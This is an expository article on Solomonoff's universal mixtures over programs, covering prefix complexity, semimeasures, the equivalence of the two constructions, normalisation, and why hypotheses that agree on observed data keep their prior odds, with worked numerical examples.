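# Universal mixtures over programs and the weight they give to untested hypotheses

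## Programs, probabilities and Bayesian mixtures

A universal mixture is a weighted average of the predictions of all programs in a very large class, with more weight on shorter programs. Each program is a hypothesis about where the data come from. The weights form a Bayesian prior, which sets how plausible each hypothesis is before any data arrive. Ray Solomonoff devised the idea around 1960 as a general method of induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

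Suppose a weather station writes 1 for a dry day and 0 for a wet one, and has written a thousand 1s in a row. One program prints 1 forever. Another prints a thousand 1s and then 0s forever. Both reproduce the record without error, but the first predicts a dry day tomorrow and the second a wet one. Each is an untested hypothesis relative to the other, because the two agree on everything observed so far and differ only on what has not been observed. Fit to the record cannot decide between them, so any method that predicts from the record needs some other basis for doing so.

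A version of this puzzle came up at the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference on artificial intelligence. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, John McCarthy, one of the organisers, thought that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input from which a given machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff offered a problem that did not seem to fit, which was to predict how a sequence continues, given its start. McCarthy replied that if a machine printed the start and then carried on, its continuation would surely look like a reasonable extrapolation. The discussion got stuck there, because many machines print the same start and then continue differently.

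### Programs as hypotheses

The simplest kind of hypothesis is a program that prints a single sequence. A more general kind computes, for any string of past symbols, the probability that the next symbol is 0 and the probability that it is 1. A program for a fair coin returns 1/2 for both every time. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole string. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 3/4, the string heads, heads, tails has probability 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 9/64.

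Write μ(x) for the probability that the data begin with the string x. The empty string has probability 1, and for every x

μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x),

because one of the two symbols must come next. Mathematicians call such an assignment a measure. A program that prints a definite sequence is the special case in which all the probability sits on that sequence. Mixed cases are common, and Gács and Vitányi give a nice one: a sequence whose even-numbered binary digits are those of π while the odd-numbered ones are random. A short program covers it, with certainty at the even places and 1/2 at the odd ones.

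Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that little is lost by considering only strings of 0s and 1s, since other inductive problems, such as classifying objects or fitting a curve, can be framed as predicting the next item in a sequence. "Next" refers to the order of observation, so a historical event not yet discovered counts as future data.

Comparing programs by length requires a single language to write them in, which a universal machine provides. A universal machine can imitate every other computer. For each machine T there is a fixed string r such that the universal machine, given r followed by a program p, produces whatever T produces from p alone. The string r acts as an interpreter for programs written for T. The universal machine that a theorist picks is called the reference machine. Changing the reference machine lengthens the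 shortest program for any object by at most the length of an interpreter, which is a fixed number of bits but may be large.

### Self-delimiting programs and Kraft's inequality

Solomonoff first thought of giving a program of n bits the weight 2^(−n). Over all binary strings, these weights add up to infinity. There are 2^n strings of length n, so each of the infinitely many lengths contributes a total weight of 1. Gács and Vitányi recount that Solomonoff's 1960 report made the sum finite with an extra shrinking factor, an ad hoc fix that later work made unnecessary.

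The cleaner solution is to allow only self-delimiting programs, meaning that the machine can determine where a program ends from its bits alone, without a blank or stop symbol after it. No valid program is then the beginning of another, which makes the set of valid programs a prefix code. By Kraft's inequality, the weights 2^(−length) of the strings in any prefix code sum to at most 1.

The proof uses an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, recorded as 0s and 1s. The sequence starts with a given codeword of n bits with probability 2^(−n). It cannot start with two different codewords, because no codeword is the beginning of another. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

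The codewords 0, 10 and 110 have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which sum to 7/8. The remaining 1/8 belongs to strings that start with 111, which do not begin with any of the codewords. The weights of the codewords 0, 1 and 01 sum to 5/4, and a machine that reads a 0 cannot determine whether to stop or read another bit.

Making a program self-delimiting lengthens it. Levin (2010), in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, the English translation of a 1971 Moscow dissertation, doubles every bit and adds 01 at the end. The string 101 becomes 11001101, and a machine that reads it in pairs stops at the first unequal pair. This doubles the length and adds two bits. Encoding only the program's length in this way, then writing out the program unchanged, takes fewer bits. For a 1,000-bit program, the overhead drops from 1,002 bits to 22.

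In his 2003 lecture *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, Solomonoff describes a program's weight as the chance that random input to the computer, here the coin flips, happens to be that program. Programs of equal length get equal weight, and a short program is more likely to come up than a long one.

### Prefix complexity

The prefix complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that produces it on the reference machine. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, since a program needs little more than the number one million and an instruction to repeat. The first million binary digits of π also have low complexity, although they look patternless.

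Most strings cannot be compressed much. There are 2^n strings of length n but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. A long record of coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity close to its length or a little above it.

The same measure applies to hypotheses. If μ is a rule that gives probabilities, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities, and 2^(−K(μ)) is a natural weight for μ. A fair coin is a simple hypothesis in this sense even though the sequences it produces are complex.

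No program can compute K in general. A search for ever shorter programs runs into some that keep running with no sign of stopping, and no general procedure can tell which of them will eventually produce the object. Solomonoff was cheerful about this in the lecture. He said that with finite computing resources, nobody can ever be certain of having found the best theory, so science will always be open to revision.

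### Programs that stop producing output

Programs that loop forever cause a second difficulty, which affects the probabilities. A program that prints a single 1 and then loops forever without printing anything more gives the string 1 probability 1, but gives both 10 and 11 probability 0. An equal mixture of this program and one that prints 1s forever gives 1 a probability of 1, 11 a probability of 1/2 and 10 a probability of 0. The probabilities of 10 and 11 should add up to the probability of 1, but they add up to only half of it.

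A semimeasure is a probability assignment that tolerates such losses. The empty string may have a probability below 1, and the equation for measures becomes an inequality:

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x).

No procedure can remove the looping programs from the list, for the same reason that no procedure computes K. In *Solomonoff Induction*, a critical survey, the philosopher of science Sterkenburg (2026) explains that a computer can mechanically list all programs, including those that stop producing output, but cannot list only those that keep producing it.

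The meaning of the missing probability is less settled. Some writers read it as the chance that the sequence ends, perhaps along with the observer. Sterkenburg finds this strained, because if binary strings can encode any prediction problem, they can also encode the end of the world, and no missing probability is needed to represent it. Sterkenburg regards the semimeasure as mainly a technical necessity, which seems the safer view. Solomonoff never liked it and preferred to rescale the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they sum to 1. In the example above, rescaling raises the probability of a second 1 from 1/2 to 1, so whether to rescale can matter a good deal for an individual prediction.

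### The Bayesian mixture and its update

Let μ₁, μ₂ and so on be a list of hypotheses with positive weights w(1), w(2) and so on, which sum to at most 1. The Bayesian mixture ξ gives a string x the weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it:

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + …

When data arrive, each weight changes by one rule. The new weight is the old weight times the likelihood, which is the probability that the hypothesis gave the data, divided by the probability that the mixture gave the data:

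new w(i) = w(i) μᵢ(x) / ξ(x).

Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag that holds equal numbers of fair coins and biased coins that land heads three times in four. The two hypotheses, "fair" and "biased", each start with weight 1/2, so the mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/8. If the coin lands heads, the weight of "fair" becomes (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ 5/8 = 2/5, and the weight of "biased" becomes (1/2 × 3/4) ÷ 5/8 = 3/5. The mixture then gives heads on the next toss a probability of 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 3/4 = 13/20, slightly more than the original 5/8.

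Under the same rule, the update multiplies the weights of the two weather programs by the same number, because each program gave the thousand dry days a probability of 1. Both weights may grow as programs that got a day wrong drop to zero, but the ratio between the two stays the same as in the prior. In a universal mixture, program length sets that ratio. The program that prints 1 forever does not need the number one thousand or the instruction to switch, so on any ordinary reference machine it is shorter and has more weight.

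Rathmanner and Hutter place the universal mixture between two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham, in their account, advised discarding all but the simplest. The mixture keeps every consistent theory and gives simpler ones more weight.

Bayes's rule works with any prior, so it does not itself favour short programs. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the prior to the non-logical axioms from which a deduction starts. Sterkenburg describes the prevailing view among Bayesians as modest, in that they take a prior to express assumptions that have no absolute justification and suit some circumstances better than others. Rathmanner and Hutter, by contrast, hold that Solomonoff's prior arguably solves the problem of formalising optimal induction. The information theorist Paul Vitányi is more guarded. In *A General System for Machine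 Learning*, a short introduction to Solomonoff's work, he credits that work with having "partially" resolved the old problem of where a valid prior comes from.

### Three kinds of untested hypothesis

The weather programs make different predictions about later data, as do two physical laws that agree on every measured case but differ at some untried temperature. The forecaster can wait, because tomorrow's weather will arrive whatever the forecast was, and one of the two programs will then lose all its weight.

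Waiting does not test hypotheses about actions an agent has not taken. Suppose an agent has two levers, and the left one has always paid one coin. In one candidate environment (the rule that produces what the agent perceives), the right lever pays nothing, and in another it pays ten coins. As long as the agent pulls only the left lever, both environments give its experience the same probability, so updating never changes their relative weights. The agent's policy (the rule that produces its actions) determines whether it ever gets evidence that distinguishes them. The policy may itself depend on the weights, so a prior that makes the right lever look bad can keep the agent from finding out that it is good.

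Some untested hypotheses are about agents that the predictor has not met. A chess player playing a stranger, for example, has to predict replies to moves that the stranger has never faced. The player can treat the stranger as part of the environment and the replies as ordinary data, which works well enough if the stranger follows a fixed program. It works less well when the stranger's moves depend on a prediction of the player's moves, and therefore on the player's reasoning. If both players predict with a universal mixture, which no program can compute, a mixture over ordinary programs may contain no exact hypothesis about either of them.

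### From Solomonoff to Hutter

Solomonoff had attended the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's lectures in Chicago and wanted a theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of Carnap's. Solomonoff's first report on this work appeared in 1960. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) set out four models of induction, one of which gave each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. Solomonoff acknowledges in the abstract that the paper presents few rigorous results. Program length as a measure of complexity was a by-product of this work. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov reached the same measure independently a few years later, with information and randomness in mind, and it is usually called Kolmogorov complexity.

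Leonid Levin, Kolmogorov's student, made the probabilities rigorous around 1970. He proved that no computable measure is universal for all computable measures, but that a universal element exists once the class includes semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below. Gács and Vitányi note that Levin reached these results by studying complexity and randomness rather than in reply to Solomonoff, whose informal style he at first found hard to digest.

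Both of them dealt with prediction by an observer who does not act. In 2000, Marcus Hutter added actions in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He starts from decision theory, which specifies the best action when the true probabilities of the environment are known, and uses a universal mixture in their place when they are unknown. The resulting agent later became known as AIXI. Hutter separates passive problems, where the agent's output leaves the environment unchanged, from active ones such as games, and maintains that the active ones do not reduce to sequence prediction. He gives strong arguments that the agent is the most intelligent unbiased one possible, but concedes that it is difficult to prove this rigorously, or even to state exactly in what sense the agent is optimal.

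## How the universal mixture is built

A universal mixture can be built in two standard ways. The first feeds random bits to a universal machine and assigns each string the probability that the machine's output starts with it. The second is a Bayesian mixture over a list of hypotheses. Both constructions produce the same priors.

### Random bits as programs

A sequence of observations has no natural end, so the first construction needs a machine that can keep producing output without halting. A monotone machine reads its input once from left to right and writes its output in the same way. It can add to its output but never revise it. Here is a very small one, with the chance that fair coin tosses lead to each kind of behaviour:

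| Input starts with | Output | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1s forever | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0s forever | 1/4 |
| 110 | a copy of the rest of the input | 1/8 |
| 111 | a single 1, then nothing more | 1/8 |

The output starts with 11 if the input starts with 0 (probability 1/2) or 11011 (probability 1/32), so the total probability is 17/32. The third row shows how a deterministic machine can represent chance by copying random bits, which makes its output a series of fair coin tosses.

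In general, the probability that the output starts with x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output starts with x.

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) defines a minimal program for x as the bits that the machine has read by the time it writes the last symbol of x. In the example, 0 is a minimal program for 11, but 00 and 01 are not. Counting them as well would count the same coin tosses twice.

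M is a Solomonoff prior if the machine is universal. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, use a universal machine that works like the table but has a row for every monotone machine. This machine first reads a self-delimiting codeword for a number i, then runs the i-th machine on the rest of the input.

### A weighted list of hypotheses

The second construction starts from a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, meaning those that a computer can approximate from below. It then averages them:

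ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x) over all semimeasures ν on the list.

The table also works as a very short list of this kind. Its four hypotheses are "all 1s", "all 0s", "fair coin" and "one 1, then nothing", with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The hypotheses give 11 the probabilities 1, 0, 1/4 and 0, so the weighted average is again 17/32.

A program can produce the full list of lower semicomputable semimeasures by listing all monotone machines. Feeding coin tosses to any of these machines yields a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and Levin proved that every such semimeasure ν arises this way. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) gives a detailed construction of a machine for ν. The construction uses a program that computes rising lower bounds for ν. Whenever the bound for a string x rises, it assigns x some unused inputs whose total coin-toss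 probability matches the rise as closely as possible. It takes them from the inputs already assigned to the string one symbol shorter, which do not run out because ν is a semimeasure. In the limit, the machine produces each x with probability ν(x).

### Why the list needs semimeasures

No program can list exactly the computable proper measures, though such a list would be tidier. If one could, the mixture over its list, with computable weights, would also be computable. Another program could then write a sequence by always choosing the next symbol to which the mixture gives the lower probability. The mixture would give the first t symbols a probability of at most 2^(−t). Yet this sequence is computable, so some hypothesis on the list gives it probability 1. If that hypothesis has weight 2^(−20), the mixture must give every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−20),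 which contradicts the limit of 2^(−21) for the first 21 symbols.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses such a sequence to show that M is not computable. Sterkenburg's survey traces the idea to Hilary Putnam's 1963 critique of Carnap's inductive logic.

Levin found that admitting semimeasures gets around the obstacle. *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* compares this to admitting partial functions, which are undefined on some inputs, into the theory of computation. The motive in both cases is to get a class that a program can list, since computable measures are already general enough for most purposes. Hutter compared seven classes of measures and semimeasures, and only the enlarged class had a member that dominates the whole class.

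Sterkenburg doubts that this is worth much. A mixture over all computable measures exists mathematically, even though no program can list its components. It is a proper measure and dominates every computable measure. Its assumption that some computable measure generates the data also seems more natural than the assumption that a semimeasure does. A theorist who is already willing to use an incomputable predictor therefore has reason to use this one. The best reply is that a computer can at least approximate the larger mixture, over semimeasures, from below, so it matters what such an approximation provides.

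### Approximation from below

Leike and Hutter describe how a computer can approximate M(x). It runs all programs in parallel, giving each a little time in turn, and whenever a program finishes writing x, it adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never falls and converges to M(x), so it is a lower bound at every stage.

Because some programs loop undetectably, there is no way to compute how far the running total is from its final value. A five-bit program that has written nothing after a trillion steps may still add 1/32 to the total.

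Rising lower bounds are enough to compute a proper measure. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so lower bounds on the other strings give an upper bound on the probability of x, and the two bounds converge. Hutter points out that a lower semicomputable measure is therefore always computable. With a semimeasure, the probabilities can add up to less than 1, which leaves a gap between the bounds. In the small machine above, the four strings of length two have a total probability of only 7/8, so the upper bound on the probability of 11 always exceeds the true value by at least 1/8.

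Prediction is harder still because the probability of the next symbol is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and the estimate can move either way as the bounds on the top and bottom improve. A forecaster who stops the computation at some point has no guarantee about the resulting estimate, not even that it is too low. Sterkenburg's doubt therefore seems fair for actual forecasting. The rising lower bounds are more useful in proofs, where they let a theorist build new semimeasures from M and know that these are also on the list.

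### Dominance

The most important property of the mixture takes two lines to prove. For any hypothesis ν on the list,

ξ(x) = 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x) + (the terms for the other hypotheses)

≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

because none of the other terms is negative. The factor 2^(−K(ν)) does not depend on x. If a hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the mixture gives every string at least about a millionth of the probability that the hypothesis gives it, however long the string is and whether or not anyone ever observes it.

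Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains the property as a bound on the advantage in accumulated evidence that any hypothesis in the class can ever have over the mixture. The usual convergence results follow from this bound.

The same argument works for M, with the length of a machine's codeword in place of K(ν). The argument requires only that each weight be positive, so it would also work with weights unrelated to simplicity. The preference for short programs affects the size of the guaranteed fraction for each hypothesis.

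### Two constructions, one class of priors

Researchers had known since around 1970 that M and ξ dominate each other, so they differ by at most constant factors. Wood and colleagues proved the stronger result that the set of Solomonoff priors, taken over all universal machines, is exactly the set of universal mixtures.

The first half follows from grouping programs by their opening codeword. Together, the programs that start with the codeword for machine i contribute that codeword's weight times the probability that machine i gives x. The sum of these contributions is a weighted average over a list of semimeasures, as in the table.

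The second half starts with a mixture and constructs a machine that has it as its prior. Each weight is split into powers of two, and the hypothesis gets one codeword for each part. A weight of 5/8, for example, splits into 1/2 and 1/8, so its hypothesis gets one codeword of one bit and one of three bits. A converse of Kraft's inequality guarantees that enough codewords exist, even when the weights are known only through rising lower bounds. Together the codewords define the machine. Sterkenburg noticed that a list of machines can cover every semimeasure without including every machine, in which case the new machine might not be universal. This gap is simple to repair, and the theorem still holds.

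The one exception is the empty string. M always gives it probability 1, because every output starts with it. A universal mixture gives it less than 1, because some semimeasures on the list do. This difference can change only the first prediction, which divides by the probability of the empty string. The exception disappears under Sterkenburg's definition of a machine, which lets some inputs produce no output string at all, not even an empty one.

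Dominance alone does not make a semimeasure a universal mixture. Wood and colleagues alter a dominant semimeasure so that the first symbol is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. The result still dominates everything on the list, but it loses no probability at the first step, whereas a universal mixture loses some at every step because some programs stop there. Any program that writes x, a string of n symbols, can be made to stop after n symbols by adding an instruction that lengthens it by K(n) bits plus a constant. The programs that stop exactly at x therefore contribute at least a fraction c × 2^(−K(n)) of M(x), for some fixed c > 0. A million takes fewer bits to specify than 739,412, so the guaranteed loss is larger after a million symbols.

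Sterkenburg's 2015 paper shows that a coin that lands heads three times in four gives the same class of priors as a fair coin, and so does almost any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. Sterkenburg concludes that two popular justifications for the prior, indifference between programs of equal length and Ockham's preference for short ones, are much weaker than they appear, because both seem to rely on the fair coin. This is a good objection to inferring either principle from the definition. The coin can still make a difference for a given machine, though, since keeping the same prior with a different coin generally requires a different machine.

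The weights are not unique either. The mixture with weights 2^(−K(i)), where i is a hypothesis's position on the list, is itself a hypothesis on the list. Any other universal mixture gives it some weight, and a theorist can redistribute that weight among the hypotheses it combines without changing any of the other mixture's probabilities. Hutter had argued that the weights 2^(−K(i)) are optimal because they dominate all other permissible weights. Sterkenburg replies that every universal mixture can be written with weights that have this property, which makes the optimality meaningless. So a hypothesis's weight depends partly on how the mixture is written. For each hypothesis, there is a largest constant c such that the mixture gives every string at least c times the probability the hypothesis gives it. This constant is the same however the mixture is written.

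### Programs that do the same thing

Many programs compute the same function, and each adds to the weight of that behaviour. The easiest way to produce duplicates is padding. If the shortest program for some behaviour has L bits, a padded version consists of a c-bit skip instruction, a self-delimiting code for n that is K(n) bits long, n bits of junk for the machine to skip, and then the original program. There are 2^n ways to fill in the junk, but the n extra bits also divide each version's weight by 2^n, so the two effects cancel. For each n, the padded versions have a total weight of 2^(−L−c−K(n)). By Kraft's inequality, the sum over all n is at most 2^(−L−c), which is a fixed fraction of the original program's weight.

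Other duplicates are harder to recognise, because no general procedure can determine whether two programs always behave alike. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* notes that Levin's list of semimeasures has repetitions. Hutter's mixture gives each position on the list its own weight, so a behaviour's weight is the sum of the weights of all the positions where it appears. Kusum, working with machines that can query an oracle, counts each distinct measure once and uses the shortest description of any of its positions.

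How good an estimate is the shortest program alone? For programs that print a finite string and halt, the answer is reassuring. Let m(x) be the total weight of the halting programs that print x. Levin's coding theorem states that

c₁ 2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c₂ 2^(−K(x)),

with constants that, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) specifies, depend only on the machine. The lower bound holds because the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. For the upper bound, a program approximates m from below and hands out codewords as it goes, giving x one of about −log₂ m(x) bits. That codeword, together with a fixed decoder, is itself a program for x.

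Suppose about a million programs of 120 bits each print the same string. Their total weight is about 2^(−100), so the string must also have a program of about 100 bits, plus a constant for the decoder. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) states that if a string has many programs, there is "also a short program".

The theorem fails for monotone machines, whose programs may run forever. Levin had conjectured that it would hold, and Péter Gács refuted the conjecture, as *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* recounts. Write Km(x) for the length of the shortest monotone program whose output starts with x. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* brings together what is known about the gap between 2^(−Km(x)) and M(x):

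- If a computable measure generates the data, then with probability 1 the two stay within a constant factor of each other as the sequence grows. The constant depends on the sequence.
- For any string, M(x) is at most a constant times Km(x)² × 2^(−Km(x)). When the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the full sum can exceed its weight by a factor of about a million, times the constant.
- No constant factor covers all strings.

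Even where the shortest program gives a good estimate of the total weight, it is a poor substitute for the total in prediction. Suppose the shortest program for the thousand dry days in the weather example prints 1s forever. It is then also the shortest program for 1,001 dry days, so counting only shortest programs gives both records the same weight. That leaves no weight for a wet day tomorrow, yet the record ending in a wet day has its own shortest program and therefore a positive weight. Together, the two continuations have more weight than the record they continue, which violates the semimeasure inequality. *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* proves that this happens whenever an extra symbol leaves Km unchanged. The full sum avoids the violation because the weight it gives the thousand dry days already includes the programs that print 0 next.

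The proof of the coding theorem for finite strings does not carry over directly to whole hypotheses, because a hypothesis assigns probabilities to infinitely many strings and no program can collect all the descriptions of one behaviour and add up their weights. In Hutter's mixture, 2^(−K(ν)) is therefore a lower bound on the weight of a behaviour, and padding gives no reason to expect much more. A behaviour could have more weight if programs can produce it in many ways that differ by more than padding.

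### Normalisation and the missing probability

In the small machine above, M(1) is 22/32, M(11) is 17/32 and M(10) is 1/32. After a first 1, the unnormalised prediction is 17/22 for another 1 and 1/22 for a 0. The remaining 4/22 is the share of the program that stops after printing the first 1.

Solomonoff's rescaling, usually called normalisation, divides by what the two continuations actually add up to:

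M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

The predictions become 17/18 and 1/18. The ratio between them is still 17 to 1, so each symbol receives a share of the missing probability in proportion to what it already had. Dominance still holds, since the new denominator is never larger than M(x) and so each step never lowers the probability of a string. But M_norm can no longer be approximated from below, because it is a ratio of two quantities whose approximations both rise.

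Another option is to count only programs with infinite output and then rescale everything by one constant. Leike and Hutter study this version, which they call the measure mixture. In the example, it gives a first 1 a probability of 9/14, or about 0.64, while M and M_norm both give 11/16, or about 0.69. Under Solomonoff's rule, a program that is about to stop still counts towards the predictions it makes before stopping. After the first 1, the two normalised versions in the example agree. The measure mixture is harder to compute because it depends on which programs will produce output forever.

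Kusum describes a third way to handle the missing probability, which uses a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about programs that may query the same oracle, and it also determines how the missing probability is divided between 0 and 1. The division need not be proportional. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never answers, the completed probability of 1 may be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7.

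For data from a computable measure, normalising makes no difference in the long run, but it can matter when only part of the data follows a rule. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and may follow no computable law. It shows that M_norm's probability for the repeated bit tends to 1 on every such sequence, but that M's does not on some of them. On those sequences, the share of probability lost to programs that stop does not tend to 0, and this keeps M's probability for the repeated bit from approaching 1 even though the wrong bit becomes very unlikely.

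In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) note that the positive result relied on an unpublished theorem for which they could find no public proof. They also think that the unnormalised version fails for some universal semimeasures but not for all. They prove that the normalised predictions converge for a slightly narrower class of patterns, and show that the convergence can be slow. Even for the simple rule of repeated bits, the probabilities given to the wrong bit can add up to infinity over the whole sequence.

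## Where an untested hypothesis gets its weight

An untested hypothesis gets its weight from the prior. The two weather programs kept their prior odds through a thousand dry days, and so does any pair of hypotheses that predict the data equally well. To see this in general, divide Bayes's rule for one hypothesis by the same rule for another. The mixture's own probability for the data cancels, which leaves

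new w(i) / new w(j) = [w(i) / w(j)] × [μᵢ(x) / μⱼ(x)].

If two hypotheses give the data the same probability, their likelihood ratio is 1 and the new odds equal the old ones. A million more observations make no difference if both hypotheses give those the same probability too. In a universal mixture, a hypothesis whose program is ten bits longer than the other's starts at odds of about 1 to 1,024 and stays there until the two give different probabilities to something observed.

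Most claims about unobserved things are not single programs. "Tomorrow will be wet" is true under many programs and false under many others. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes the probability of a claim H after data x as

ξ(H | x) = the sum of new w(ν) × ν(H | x) over all hypotheses ν.

If every program prints a definite sequence, each ν(H | x) is either 1 or 0. The probability of H is then the total updated weight of the programs that are consistent with x and make H true. Observations can change this total only where programs link the observed to the unobserved, as when one law covers all ravens or two agents run the same code.

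Under a prior without such links, data don't change the probabilities for unseen cases. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return a whole number in the same range. Suppose the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and exactly one in nineteen of them gives any particular value for f(0). Equal weights on all functions therefore give each value of f(0) a probability of 1/19, both before and after the data are seen.

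One of the surviving functions is f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. Another is the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19. The product is zero at all three observed inputs, so the two functions agree there, but the second returns 9 at 0. Both fit the observations equally well, so a universal mixture on an ordinary reference machine gives the first more weight only because its program is shorter.

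Equal weights make the values at different inputs independent of one another, which is a strong assumption even though equal weights may look neutral. A long history of learning does not solve this problem. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures that are each born to compute one function and die if they give a wrong answer. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors of three days of tests do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth. The same reasoning applies to neural networks, since fitting the training inputs does not determine their behaviour on other inputs. A network that does well on other inputs must owe part of its success to a bias it had before training.

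### Three programs and a thousand 1s

A mixture of three programs is enough to show the mechanism. The program lengths are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and the shares are the weights rescaled to sum to 1.

| Program | Length | Share at the start | Share after two 1s | Share after a thousand 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 3 bits | 1024/1537 | 1024/1025 | 1024/1025 |
| alternate 1 and 0 | 4 bits | 512/1537 | 0 | 0 |
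| a thousand 1s, then 0s | 13 bits | 1/1537 | 1/1025 | 1/1025 |

All three programs print a 1 first, so the first observation changes nothing. The second 1 eliminates the alternating program. The ratio of the other two programs' weights is still 1,024 to 1, as it was at the start, and the next 998 observations don't change it. Observation 1,001 eliminates one of the two. If it is a 0, it eliminates the program that had almost all the weight.

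After two 1s, the probability that observation 1,001 will be 0 rises from 1/1537 to 1/1025, an increase of about half. The two 1s rule out the alternating program, which predicts a 1 at that observation, and this leaves a larger share for the program that predicts a 0.

A thousand 1s give no more confidence than two in this mixture, but they would in a larger one, because a longer run tests more programs. Suppose we add a fair coin with a 3-bit program. Each further 1 halves its weight relative to "always 1", so after ten 1s it has fallen to the level of the 13-bit program, and after a thousand it has practically vanished. The weight of the 13-bit program relative to "always 1" is still unchanged. A hypothesis that loses a little weight on every observation can thus end up with far less than one that is badly wrong about a single later case.

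### The probability of a change after n 1s

The full universal mixture contains a program that switches after n 1s for every n. Write 1^n for a run of n 1s. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves that the probability of a 0 straight after the run is

M(0 | 1^n) ≈ 2^(−K(n)),

where ≈ means equal up to constant factors that do not depend on n. The probability of a change is roughly the weight of the shortest description of when it happens.

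The lower bound extends the earlier argument about programs that stop after n symbols. The instruction that stops a program after n symbols adds K(n) bits plus a constant to the program's length, and it can also make the program print a 0 before stopping. Programs altered this way give the string of n 1s followed by a 0 a weight of at least a fixed multiple of 2^(−K(n)) × M(1^n). Dividing by M(1^n) gives the bound.

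The upper bound uses the fact that a sequence can have its first 0 in only one place. The probabilities of 0, 10, 110 and so on therefore add up to at most 1, and a computer can approximate each from below. As in the coding theorem, a program can turn such probabilities into codewords for the numbers n. These codewords can be shorter than K(n) by at most a constant, so the probability of n 1s followed by a 0 is at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)). Dividing by M(1^n) increases this bound by at most another constant factor, because the short program that prints 1s forever keeps M(1^n) above a fixed positive number.

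The lower bound holds for the wrong next symbol on any sequence. The upper bound becomes 2^(2Km − K(n)), up to a constant, where Km is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence so far. If that program is 20 bits long, the upper bound is looser by a factor of 2^40, about a trillion. Ignoring constants, it rules out nothing until n is around a billion. Hutter calls these bounds weak, which is true for any sequence much more complex than a run of 1s.

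The probability of a change right after a run of length n depends mostly on how short a description n has, although the formula can suggest that a long run is itself evidence against a change at the next step. Well before the run reaches a thousand, the probability of a first 0 at place 1,001 is already about 2^(−K(1000)), and the rest of the run can alter it only by a constant factor. The total weight of all the changes still to come does shrink as the run continues, because each place that passes without a 0 eliminates the programs that put one there.

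### Why the probability falls unevenly

Most numbers, like most strings, have no description much shorter than their binary digits. A number n has about log₂ n binary digits, so for most n, the probability of a 0 after n 1s is at most about 1/n. Some numbers have much shorter descriptions. A typical number near a thousand needs ten binary digits, but a program can specify 1,024 more briefly as 2^10. A 0 is therefore more likely after 1,024 1s than after a typical run of similar length.

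At this size, the advantage is only a few bits, and the constants in the formula could outweigh it on a machine where powers are awkward to compute. For much larger numbers, the advantage exceeds the constants. A typical number near 2^1000 needs about a thousand bits, while 2^1000 itself needs perhaps twenty for the exponent, plus the instruction to compute the power.

There are infinitely many such simple numbers. But by Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−K(n)) over all n is at most 1, so the probabilities of a 0 after each length of run have a finite sum. If they fell smoothly as 1/n, the sum would be infinite. The spikes must therefore become rarer or smaller as the run goes on.

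*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes the resulting convergence as both fast and slow. It is fast because the total error is finite, but slow because the probability of a change repeatedly rises above any computable curve that falls to 0. However slowly the curve falls, there are always later numbers n simple enough that 2^(−K(n)) exceeds it.

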